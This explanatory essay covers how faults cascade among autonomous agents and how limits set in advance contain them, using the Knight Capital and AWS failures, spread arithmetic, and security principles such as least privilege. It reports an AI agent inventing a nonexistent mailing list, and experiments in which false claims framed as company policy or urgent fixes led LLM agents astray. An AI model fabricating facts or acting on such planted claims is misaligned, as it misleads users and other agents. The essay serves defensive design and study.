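# Limiting autonomous agents in advance so that one failure does not cascade

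## Autonomous agents, cascades and limits set in advance

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Stockbrokers and data centres have run such systems for decades, and many firms now add agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots. When many agents depend on one another, a fault in one can spread to the rest faster than people can respond. One response is to set limits in advance on what the agents may do, what they can read and contact, how fast they act, and how much a single failure can destroy. These limits cost money and cause inconvenience from the first day, while the accident they guard against may never happen.

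### What makes a system autonomous

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a trading program called SMARS. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, SMARS took in a customer's order and sent out one or more smaller orders to fill it, depending on how many shares were on offer at different trading venues. The smaller orders went out far too fast for anyone at Knight to approve them.

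Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, relies on automation to keep its services reachable. A program that needs DynamoDB, an AWS database, first looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of entries there, and the machines behind them constantly fail or fill up. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that handle this. The Planner monitors the machines and draws up new plans for where traffic should go, and the Enactor, which runs in three independent copies, writes those plans into the directory.

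A language model by itself only produces text, and an agent runs the model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, breaks the loop into three repeated steps: plan how to make progress, act with the tools available, and observe the outcome. For example, if the task is a complaint about a missing parcel, the model writes a plan to look up the order. Ordinary software around the model turns that text into a database query and feeds the result back in. The result shows two parcels, one of them delivered, so the model's next plan is different. Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents* distinguishes agents, which respond to the results of their own actions, from chatbots, which answer and wait.

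Reid and colleagues study only agents that contain a language model, though they grant that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation also have loops. The wider sense of "agent" is the useful one for cascades, because a fault can pass through old trading code as well as through a language model.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) measures autonomy by how far designers let an agent run without its user, on a scale from a user who makes all the decisions to one who only observes. This is largely separate from what the agent can do. In the paper's example, an agent that can only call a calculator is highly autonomous because it runs all day in the background unsupervised, though it can do very little. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback is less autonomous but could do far more damage. There is no standard way to measure autonomy,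 according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), but an agent gains autonomy only as people direct and oversee it less.

### Capability and authority

An agent's capability is what it can do if nothing external stops it, and its authority is what the surrounding system permits it to do. People often confuse the two when discussing agents, but the case for limiting agents depends on distinguishing them.

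In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work on rules for agents at the oil company ExxonMobil, grade an agent's capability and permission separately, each on five levels. Reviewers first assess what the agent can do, which sets a ceiling. Then they decide how much of that the company will allow, based on the damage a mistake could cause and whether anyone could undo it. For example, people can undo a change to source code but not a command that a chemical plant has already carried out. Similarly, an employee may be able to negotiate a contract but still need a manager's approval to sign it.

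*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) contrasts a system that recommends a firewall change with one that deploys it. Both might run on the same model and have the same information, but only the second can cut off a network by mistake. Testing doesn't help much with this because most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out. A firm that reads the scores learns what an agent can do but little about how much it will do unasked.

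A limit reduces an agent's authority only if something other than the agent enforces it. If an agent is instructed never to refund more than $100, but the payment system will pay out $10,000 on request, the agent still has the authority to refund $10,000. A preventive limit is a restriction in force before any fault appears, such as a payment system that rejects refunds over $100. Applying least privilege, the old security rule that each part of a system gets only the authority its task needs, produces many such limits.

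### Cascades

A cascade is a failure in one part that causes failures in others, which cause further failures. AWS had one on 19 and 20 October 2025.

One copy of the Enactor was running late. It had checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and that check was out of date by the time the copy wrote to DynamoDB's main entry for the region. Meanwhile, a second copy had applied a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The late copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which removed every address from the entry. The automation could not repair the empty entry, so engineers had to do it by hand.

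That took until 2:25 in the morning, a little over two and a half hours after the fault, but the disruption continued until 2:20 in the afternoon. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's rental servers had lost contact with many of them, and when it tried to reconnect, there were so many that the attempts timed out. Engineers fixed this, but that left a backlog in the network settings, so new servers started without working connections. Automatic health checks then failed and pulled healthy equipment out of service. Engineers switched off part of that automatic response at 9:36, seven hours after AWS had fixed the original fault.

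Faults spread between language-model agents through text. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts a false claim as having spread only when another agent adopts it as a premise for its own work, not when the agent merely repeats it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how storage makes this worse. Agents often summarise their notes, and after enough summaries only the conclusion survives, which the next agent takes as given. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds repetition as a cause, since a repeated claim gains unwarranted support.

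A small example of a cascade occurred in 2025 in a public experiment called the AI Village. Four agents, each with its own computer, were using a group chat to organise an event. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, written by the experiment's organisers, OpenAI's o3 made up a 93-person mailing list and told another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name. All four then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Reid and colleagues note that the error spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies.

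Errors don't always grow as they travel, though. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran chains of three agents and scored the factually inconsistent claims at each step. The score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, though the answers lost some quality. Each agent in those chains refined the previous agent's answer, so the setup included a second look. An agent that finds a file in a shared folder hasn't been asked to refine it and may just use it, as in the Village.

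The shared folder is probably the more realistic danger for now. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect their agents to one another. The agents interact by accident, through documents, calendars and code they all use.

### Prevention, detection and recovery

Safeguards come in three kinds: prevention, which is in place before a fault occurs; detection, which identifies the fault; and recovery, which stops it and repairs the damage. Reid and colleagues count detection as part of recovery, but people can notice a fault without being able to stop it, as happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012.

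The failure that morning was closer to a runaway than to a cascade, because one program repeated one error very fast. A few days earlier, a technician had installed new code on only seven of SMARS's eight servers. The eighth still had an old routine that, since a change in 2005, had been unable to register when an order was full. The new orders accidentally switched it on. It kept buying and selling for customers whose orders it had already filled, and 212 orders became 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

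Knight had a chance to catch the error before the market opened. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the opening, one of its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and identified the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but that account collected trades from several sources and they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from.

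Knight's engineers made things worse when they tried to fix the problem. While SMARS was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old routine was still on those servers, and it started running there too.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in long and short positions combined, more than 3,000 times the limit.

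An enforced limit would have stopped the trading much sooner, but the eighth server would still have been missing the code and would still have malfunctioned. A limit is "preventive" only in the sense that someone sets it in advance; the fault can still happen. Because the same account held positions from other sources, a hard stop might also have interrupted ordinary business on days when nothing was wrong.

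When the SEC (2013) announced the penalty, Daniel Hawke, one of its enforcement officials, said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. Both questions are worth asking before a system fails.

### A shop with 40 agents

A hypothetical online shop runs 40 agents. Five pay refunds, and the other 35 order stock or start and stop servers. All 40 read a shared set of notes on what other agents have learned about customers, suppliers and the shop's rules. An agent then writes a false rule into the notes: refund any late order in full, and don't ask for the goods back.

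What decides whether this costs the shop one wrong refund or thousands?

The damage depends first on whether the agent that wrote the note was allowed to write refund rules. If the store accepts such rules only from a manager, the false one never gets in. If it does get in, the five refund agents may follow it as a rule or check it as a claim. Speed also matters, because five agents that each pay a refund every few seconds will do a lot of damage before anyone reads the store in the morning, while agents that wait for a daily batch will do none until the batch goes out. A cap on the day's total refunds would limit the loss to a known amount even if nobody noticed the problem.

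The fault can also spread beyond the refund desk and become a cascade. An agent that orders stock might read the same note, infer that late goods won't be returned, and order replacements the shop doesn't need. Deleting the note won't stop the cascade if agents have already copied the rule into their own notes, and it won't recover the money.

Each refund agent in this story read the shop's rule and applied it, which may be exactly what its designers intended. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the general point that agents which are each safe alone may not be safe together. A better language model might write fewer false rules, or flag more of those it reads, but the worst that could happen to the shop in a day still depends on the system around the model.

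Firms seldom set limits to keep such a fault small until something has gone wrong. After its October outage, AWS announced a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failure. Ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million to a different automated error, and it fixed the system responsible without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Both examples come from failures that became public, so they leave out firms that set limits in time and had no outage to explain.

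## How one failure spreads to many systems

The false refund rule in the shop's notes might stop at the first agent that reads it, or reach all 40. How far it spreads depends mostly on how many agents read each faulty output and how likely each one is to repeat the fault.

### The spread number

If there are k readers and each has probability p of repeating the fault, each failure causes k × p further failures on average. This average, the spread number R, is the same quantity epidemiologists use to judge whether a disease will spread.

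Any of the shop's agents can open the shared notes, but suppose each agent reads only the notes that concern its own tasks, so that each note has five readers. If each reader has a 30% chance of copying the false rule into its own notes, R is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The first failure causes 1.5 more on average, those cause 2.25, and those cause about 3.4. By this arithmetic, the total passes 40 at the seventh step. In practice, growth slows before then because more and more of the readers already have the fault, and it stops when every agent has it.

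If R is below 1, each step is smaller than the one before and the cascade dies out. The expected total number of failures, T, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + … Everything after the first 1 equals R times the whole series, so T = 1 + RT, and T = 1/(1 − R). With three readers per note instead of five, R is 0.9 and the total is about 10. With five readers who each repeat the rule only 10% of the time, R is 0.5 and the total is 2.

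Small changes in R matter far more when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total only from 2 to 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. An organization whose R is near 1 could double its losses by switching to a model that is slightly easier to fool.

These are averages, and single cases depend heavily on luck. When R is 1.5, there is a 17% chance that none of the five readers repeats the rule. The cascade can also die out later. Let q be the chance that it dies out at some point. Each reader must then either ignore the fault (probability 0.7) or repeat it and start a branch that itself dies out (0.3q). So q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁵, which gives q of about 0.32. Even with R at 1.5, nearly a third of false notes in this shop would die out without intervention, so a manager who sees one die out learns little about whether the next one will.

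The model gives every output the same number of readers, but in real systems some outputs often have many more readers than others. If all 39 other agents read every note, p would have to stay below about 2.6% to keep R under 1. A system that sends one file to every machine on a network, as Cloudflare's did before its outage of November 2025, has a much larger k still. The model also ignores how long each step takes and assumes that no agent ever corrects a note. Finally, it treats each reading as an independent chance event, regardless of what else the reader has seen.

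### Thresholds

An agent that compares its sources can be modelled as a member of a network with a threshold for change. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) uses this rule, under which a member changes only when a large enough share of its neighbours has changed.

Suppose one of the shop's stock agents accepts a new rule once a quarter of its sources agree on it. One false note is enough if the agent has four sources, but it takes five if the agent has 20. *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains Watts's distinction between "vulnerable" members, which change after one neighbour does, and "stable" members, which need more. A small fault needs a path of vulnerable agents to start spreading, but once it has converted enough of them, stable agents can change too.

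Connections therefore have a more complicated effect than in R = kp, where an extra reader always makes things worse. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* explains that large cascades on a random network occur only when the average number of connections lies between a lower and an upper limit. Below the lower limit, the network is split into separate pieces, so a fault cannot spread far. Above the upper limit, each member has so many neighbours that a change in one of them is rarely enough to change it too.

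The simple model and Watts's threshold model differ in how earlier failures affect later ones. In a threshold model, according to *Efficient message passing for cascade size distributions*, the chance that one neighbour makes an agent change depends on how many others have already changed. If each false note independently has a 30% chance of converting a reader, three notes convert the reader 66% of the time. With a threshold, the same three notes may have no effect, and a fourth may be certain to convert the reader.

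Agents built on language models probably fall in between. Repetition makes a claim more convincing to them, but they can't always tell 20 independent notes from 20 copies of one note. If the notes are copies, having many sources doesn't protect the stock agent, because the original error supplies the whole quarter it needs.

Watts wanted to explain why small shocks occasionally cause very large cascades when most of them cause nothing. In such a system, a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety.

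### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some failures continue after engineers have removed their trigger. In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson and colleagues called these metastable failures, with examples from years of running large systems. The trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there.

Retries are the most common feedback loop. Take a server that can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Programs that get no answer try twice more. If a fault stops the server for a minute, every request fails and the retries raise the load to 240 a second. When the fault ends, the server still receives 240 requests a second but can answer only 100. Most requests time out, so the programs try again and the load stays high. A server that normally received 30 requests a second would recover by itself, because three attempts at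 every request make only 90 a second.

Running at 80 is much cheaper than running at 30, so operators accept the risk. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that stores recent answers and handles nine in ten requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

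Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures of this kind, including at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. The failures most often lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one outage at IBM lasted over three days. In more than half of them, engineers had to turn work away before the system could recover. Many of the reports were vague, so the classification involved some judgement. Companies also tend to publish reports only on severe outages, so the sample can't show how often a brief overload passes harmlessly.

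Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Still, nobody had a general method for protecting a system against metastable failures it hadn't yet suffered, which Bronson and colleagues called an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) made some progress by combining queueing theory with simulations to predict the conditions under which a simple example service would become vulnerable. An engineer could make such predictions before any outage, at least for a service simple enough to model.

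### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage included at least one overload of this kind. The empty directory entry that started the outage accounted for less than a fifth of the total disruption. The times below come from AWS and are in Pacific time.

| Part of AWS | Period of trouble | What prolonged it |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB, the database | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | The automation couldn't replace the empty entry |
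| Starting new servers | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | Reconnection attempts timed out, then network settings fell behind |
| Load balancers, which share requests among servers | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Health checks took working equipment out of service |

The original fault was a race condition, in which the result depended on which of two processes finished first. AWS runs several copies of the Enactor in case one fails, but two copies can't update the same entry at once, so one has to wait and try again. The late copy had fallen behind because it had to retry several entries. When the clean-up deleted that copy's old plan, it left the records in a state that stopped every Enactor from installing a new one, so people had to step in.

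Engineers took until 12:38 a.m. to trace the trouble to the directory. The outage had also disabled internal tools they needed for the repair, and they got these working again by 1:15. They had restored the directory entry by 2:25.

By then the fault had reached the system that manages AWS's physical servers. This system holds a temporary lease on each machine and must renew it every few minutes through a check that depends on DynamoDB. While that database was unreachable, leases gradually expired across the region. Customers' existing servers kept running, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

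After DynamoDB came back at 2:25, every time an attempt to renew a lease timed out, another attempt was added to the queue. As in the retry example, the overload continued after its trigger was gone. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers began restricting incoming work and restarting some of the management machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 every lease was back.

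Between 6:21 and 10:36, the backlog in the network settings then slowed new servers' connections, and health checks turned this delay into a loss of working capacity. The checking system brought new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, then removed them when it couldn't reach them. A later check would succeed and put them back. This switching overloaded the checking system, so its checks ran late, and the delays triggered an automatic response that moved traffic away from whole groups of data centres. Some applications didn't have enough healthy equipment left to carry their load. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, more than two and a half hours before engineers switched off the automatic response and ended the connection errors.

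Other services failed through dependencies that customers could hardly have known about. People calling companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. In every AWS region, users of Redshift, a data warehouse, lost one way of logging in because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in the affected region.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against wrong plans. Besides the cap on how much capacity a load balancer can remove, it announced tests of how the server-management system recovers and a limit on incoming work based on the length of the queue. Both limits would have applied to later parts of the cascade, so they would not have prevented the race but might have ended the disruption hours earlier.

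### Complex interaction and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for accidents like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that we should expect serious accidents in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling.

Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. Coupling is tight when one step follows another quickly, with little slack between them. A university has many complex interactions, but they are loosely coupled, so a cancelled seminar does no immediate damage elsewhere. A dam is tightly coupled, but its operators understand what will happen if a gate fails. American share trading had both properties during the Flash Crash of May 2010, when prices collapsed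 and largely recovered within about half an hour.

AWS also had complex interaction, such as Redshift's dependence on a distant region, and tight coupling, such as the leases, which started to expire within minutes of losing the database.

Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts, and therefore interactions. The AWS outage fits this warning. AWS ran several Enactors for safety, and two of them interfered with each other. Its health checks, meant to protect customers from broken equipment, removed working equipment from service. Anyone who designs a preventive limit has to consider what the limit will do when its information is wrong.

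Other researchers thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They pointed to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have had few serious accidents. They credited this record to training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting small errors. The theory is also hard to test, because it's easy to find complexity and tight coupling in any system after it has failed. It seems most useful for identifying where failures might spread. It doesn't give the probability of an accident, so it can't be used to work out how much a limit is worth.

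### Errors that arrive as plausible text

AWS's customer support site was designed to carry on without the system that supplies account information if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system gave wrong responses instead, so the fallback never started and customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours.

A program that crashes usually sends nothing, or something the next program can't read. But when an agent built on a language model fails, it often sends a false claim in a well-written message with the usual format, and nothing in the message would cause ordinary software to reject it. The next agent may then reword the claim, so searching for the original sentence won't find every copy.

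*From Spark to Fire* measured how far such a claim can spread. The researchers set up groups of three or four agents in six popular software frameworks and gave one agent in each group an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, an average of 89% did. Several groups included an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

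Those figures are probably too high for ordinary mistakes, because the researchers put the notice into the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. In a separate test, they inserted a false claim as a message, and it hardly ever reached the final result, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so 47% of the time. When they presented the claim as company policy, it succeeded 85% to 100% of the time in five frameworks. Calling it an urgent security fix worked about as well. In the sixth framework, CrewAI, between about a third and a half of these disguised claims got through.

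So p depends heavily on wording. An attacker would choose dangerous wording on purpose, but the shop's false note has it by accident, because it reads like a rule. p also depends on the reader's task. In the chains described earlier, where each agent refined the previous answer, the share of inconsistent claims fell.

In groups where a supervisor passes messages between workers, an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent. An error that began with a worker could spread only if the supervisor adopted it, so the infection rate was lower, at 10% in one framework and 16% in another.

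*From Spark to Fire* also gives a formula for early growth that extends R = kp to include recovery. If an agent has a chance δ of dropping a false claim in each round, it holds the claim for 1/δ rounds on average and can pass it on in each one. The spread number is then roughly kp/δ, where k is now the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom, which measures how densely the agents are connected.

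To estimate these quantities, the researchers gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. When all five read one another's messages, the estimate of p was 0.37. Each agent had four readers, so one carrier would produce about 1.5 new carriers per round, close to the invented figure for the shop. The estimate of δ was only 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the codeword. But repeating a codeword is easier than adopting a false belief, so these numbers are better estimates of copying than of persuasion.

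The formula also fails for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. The eigenvalue is then zero, which implies no growth, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in a chain of five. A fault in a chain reaches one new agent at a time, so its spread never accelerates, but a short chain can still fail completely. In the simple model too, a fault would spread through most small teams at an R of 0.9, even though that value sounds safe. *From Spark to Fire* describes the formula as a heuristic that should not be used as a calibrated predictor.

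In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) study the routes that errors take more than how the errors are worded. Their program monitors four channels: messages between agents, shared memory, tool outputs, and the agents' behaviour as they carry out tasks. It estimates one agent's influence on another by how much the first agent's activity improves predictions of what the second does next, compared with predictions from the second agent's history alone.

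One warning sign is influence that spreads over several channels. The program scores this from 0, when a single channel carries everything, to 1, when all four carry equal amounts. It raises a flag at 0.5, the score for an even split between two channels. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the program detected cascades earlier and more accurately than filters that read the messages, and slowed the agents by less than 1%. They built it to catch deliberate attacks, so its performance on honest mistakes is less certain. Also, even when one agent's behavior predicts another's, the first may not have influenced the second, since both may be reacting to the same outside event. Still, the work shows that a firm using R = kp will underestimate k if it counts only the messages between its agents, because agents also read one another's files and tool results.

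### Fewer connections and slower action

A firm can lower k by giving each output fewer readers. The results for supervisors and workers suggest that it should start with the hubs, since restricting who can write to the notes that everyone reads will probably achieve more than removing connections evenly. Under Watts's thresholds, however, an agent left with only one source will accept whatever that source contains, so the firm should try to keep the connections that give an agent independent evidence. Fewer connections also make the agents less useful. If the shop's stock agents can't read the refund agents' notes, they will avoid the false rule but also miss the fact that customers keep returning a faulty kettle.

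Slower action gives people and other programs time to step in. Seven steps of the shop's cascade take little more than a minute at ten seconds each, but a week if agents read new notes only once a day. The delay doesn't change R, so it helps only if people or programs use the time to intervene.

Checking the messages between agents can lower p. *From Spark to Fire* describes a program that splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and sends back any that conflict. In one group with a supervisor, the fastest version of the program cut the estimated p from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents that adopted the error fell from 80% to 18%. Across the main tests, successful runs with this version took 150 seconds on average, compared with 92 seconds when agents only reviewed their own messages. Without the ability to hold back or return messages,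 the program left only 3% of final results free of the error, about the same as with no defence.

Slowing down can also cause failures. Restricting incoming work helped AWS's engineers clear the queue of expired leases, but the outage began because one Enactor was slow and relied on a check it had made too early. An agent that has to wait should therefore check again immediately before it acts.

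## Bounded agency: limiting what an agent may do

Fewer connections and slower action make it harder for a fault to spread. An operator can also restrict in advance what an agent may do once a fault reaches it. Bounded agency is agency deliberately limited in information, permissions, resources or scope of action.

### Hard and soft bounds

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) argues that AI developers should put more effort into systems of many deliberately limited agents, rather than rely only on making single agents more capable. It defines an agent as bounded with respect to a set of goals when something about its information, design, resources or available actions keeps it from achieving all of them perfectly or at no cost. Every real agent is bounded for some goals, since none has unlimited time and knowledge. A bound makes an agent safer only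 if it rules out actions that could do serious harm, so designers have to choose bounds with those actions in mind.

Hard bounds, such as a permission system, a fixed computation budget or a ban on outside communication, make an action impossible. Soft bounds discourage an action, for instance by penalizing large side effects.

Suppose the online shop trains a refund agent to maximise a score, with one point for each complaint it closes and one point off for every $100 it refunds. The agent will pay up to $100 to close a complaint. If the shop later makes urgent complaints worth five points, it will pay up to $500 to close one. A $100 cap in the payment system would hold in both cases. The penalty does give the agent a reason to prefer a $10 refund to a $90 one, while the cap treats them alike. But a penalty in training only influences the agent's choices and doesn't limit what it is authorised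 to do.

Hyland and colleagues list possible bounds for the different parts of an agent. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Part of the agent | Possible bounds | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Restricted data, filtered input | It sees only the order under complaint |
| Action | Fewer tools, permissions | It can pay refunds but can't change prices |
| Memory | Limited context, forgetting | It starts each complaint without old notes |
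| Planning | Budgets for planning | It must stop after 20 steps |
| Goals | Narrow tasks, penalties | It loses points for large refunds |

An agent may make up for a limit on one of these parts by using another. For example, a refund agent without a memory might leave notes for itself in the comment field of an order. Hyland and colleagues list how reliably a designer can prevent this as an open problem.

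### Skill, intentions and indirect power

A bounded agent can be very good at its job. Hyland and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is effectively perfect at the arithmetic it supports but can't prove a theorem. It is bounded for some goals and not for others, so a buyer learns little from the word "bounded" unless the seller also says what the agent can't do.

The number of permissions an agent has is a poor measure of how bounded it is. If an agent can only refund one order, up to $100, the worst case is about the same however capable it is. But a highly capable agent that can only send e-mail could persuade employees to do what it can't do itself.

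A weak agent with full administrator rights counts as bounded under the definition because it fails at most of what people ask of it, but it could still delete the customer database with one mistaken command. Even software with no intelligence can cause a disaster, as an old trading routine did at Knight Capital.

An honest refund agent can still follow a false rule, so good intentions don't limit what an agent can do. A cap on refunds works equally well on honest and malicious agents, provided they can't change it.

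Bounded agency also differs from bounded rationality, an idea of the economist Herbert Simon. Simon found that people who lack the time and knowledge to compare every option often settle for one that is good enough. His theory takes the limits as given, whereas a designer of bounded agents chooses them. Hyland and colleagues note that later theories in this tradition explain how a limited agent should make the best of its resources, but not which limits would make an agent safe.

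A coordinator that can command every bounded agent is the hardest case. Its only permission may be to send instructions, but if the refund agents pay whatever it tells them to, it can in effect spend the shop's money. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) shows how far a check for such indirect power has to go. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file, an administrator must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on.

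### Three security principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting computer systems, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Three of these principles matter most for limiting agents.

Under least privilege, an airline's reservation agent may book seats for people whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list. The airline might keep that list from reservation agents so that the right manager reviews any police request for it. The main purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also gives privileged programs fewer ways to affect one another, which should make a system less prone to the complex interactions that worried Perrow.

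Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object. Checks take time, so engineers like to store and reuse the results, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder advise treating with suspicion. If the payment system stores a "yes" in the morning and the shop withdraws the agent's right to pay refunds at noon, the agent can keep paying them all afternoon. The delayed Enactor at AWS similarly relied on an old check, although that check was of a plan's age, not of the Enactor's authority.

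Fail-safe defaults let an agent do only what someone has permitted. Suppose the shop installs a new tool that issues gift cards. If the shop keeps a list of forbidden tools and forgets to add this one, every agent can issue gift cards, and the staff may not notice for months. With a list of permitted tools, the same omission makes the agent that needs the tool fail that day, and somebody fixes the list.

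Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves careful review but may still be sound.

### The confused deputy

In about 1977, a program destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, without exceeding its permissions. Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a few details changed.

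The program was a compiler, which turns programmers' code into a form that a computer can run. Anyone who used it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write to SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

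The failure occurred because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using for each file. Hardy therefore called it a confused deputy. A stricter identity check would have made no difference, because the system had already identified the compiler correctly.

The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse to write debugging output to the SYSX directory, because some users had a legitimate reason to send it there. Blocking only the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because other files in the directory were sensitive too. The engineers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

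Hardy's remedy was an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and gives its holder permission to use it. Security engineers call this ticket a "capability", a term unrelated to an agent's abilities. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user who had no ticket for the billing file couldn't pass one on. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, gives a modern version in which the user's program opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never handles a file name.

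By 1988 Hardy worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on such tickets, so he had a stake in the idea. He reported that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones using lists of authorised users.

The shop's refund agents could easily become confused deputies. If an agent may refund any order, a customer could ask it to refund order 5120, which belongs to somebody else, and the payment system would pay because the request came from an authorised agent. To prevent this, the shop's login software could give each customer tickets for their own orders, and the payment system would reject any refund request without a ticket for that order. Customers could still lie about their own orders, since a ticket proves only that the order is theirs.

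### Passing authority from agent to agent

Agents often hand part of a task to other agents, which may hand part of it on again. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, use a rule that keeps authority from growing along the way. They call the agent that hands out work the parent and the agent that receives it the child. An agent's grant is the most that the administrator ever allows it, and its scope is what it may do in the present task. The rule is

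Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child) ∩ Scope(parent)

A child agent's scope must lie within both its own grant and its parent's scope. Suppose a service agent is handling a complaint about order 5120 and may refund up to $80 on that order. It passes the job to a refund agent whose grant allows refunds of up to $100 on any order. The refund agent may then refund up to $80 on order 5120. If a false note leads it to try to refund order 5121 as well, that refund fails because the service agent had no authority over that order. If the service agent could instead refund the full price of a $150 order, the refund agent's own grant would limit the refund to $100.

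The rule can block useful work. For example, the refund agent may call on an e-mail agent to confirm the payment to the customer. The e-mail agent's grant covers such messages, but the refund agent's scope doesn't, so the message isn't sent. To fix this, the administrator has to let both the refund agent and the service agent above it send e-mail, though neither needs to for its own work. Authority therefore collects at the top of the tree, where one faulty agent could misuse all of it. Starting a separate tree for each job would reduce the problem.

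The rule also limits each child but not the children's total. If the service agent starts 20 refund agents for the same order, each within an $80 scope, together they could pay out $1,600. Zhan and colleagues also set quotas and deadlines for whole branches of the tree. To enforce these limits, a program on each machine checks every action, and the agents never hold the passwords to the broker or the devices.

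At Tymshare, the user had no authority over the billing records or the compiler's statistics file, so the rule would have saved the records but also stopped the compiler from recording its statistics. A program that needs some authority of its own as well as the user's still has to keep the two separate, as Hardy's tickets do.

### Least agency

Two agents with the same permissions may differ in how often they stop to ask. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, recommends "least agency" in its December 2025 list of the ten most serious risks of AI agents, written with more than 100 contributors. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains this as granting agents only the minimum autonomy. Auth0, a company that sells login software, distinguishes least privilege, which concerns what an agent can access, from least agency, which concerns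 how freely it may use that access without checking back.

A refund agent in the shop might be allowed only to propose refunds, to pay small ones without approval, or to pay all of them without approval. If the shop handles 400 refunds a day and a person needs two minutes to review each, reviewing them all takes more than 13 hours. If only refunds over $50 need approval, and one in ten is that large, review takes 80 minutes. The payment system has to enforce the $50 threshold, because a false rule in the notes could override an instruction to the agent to ask for approval.

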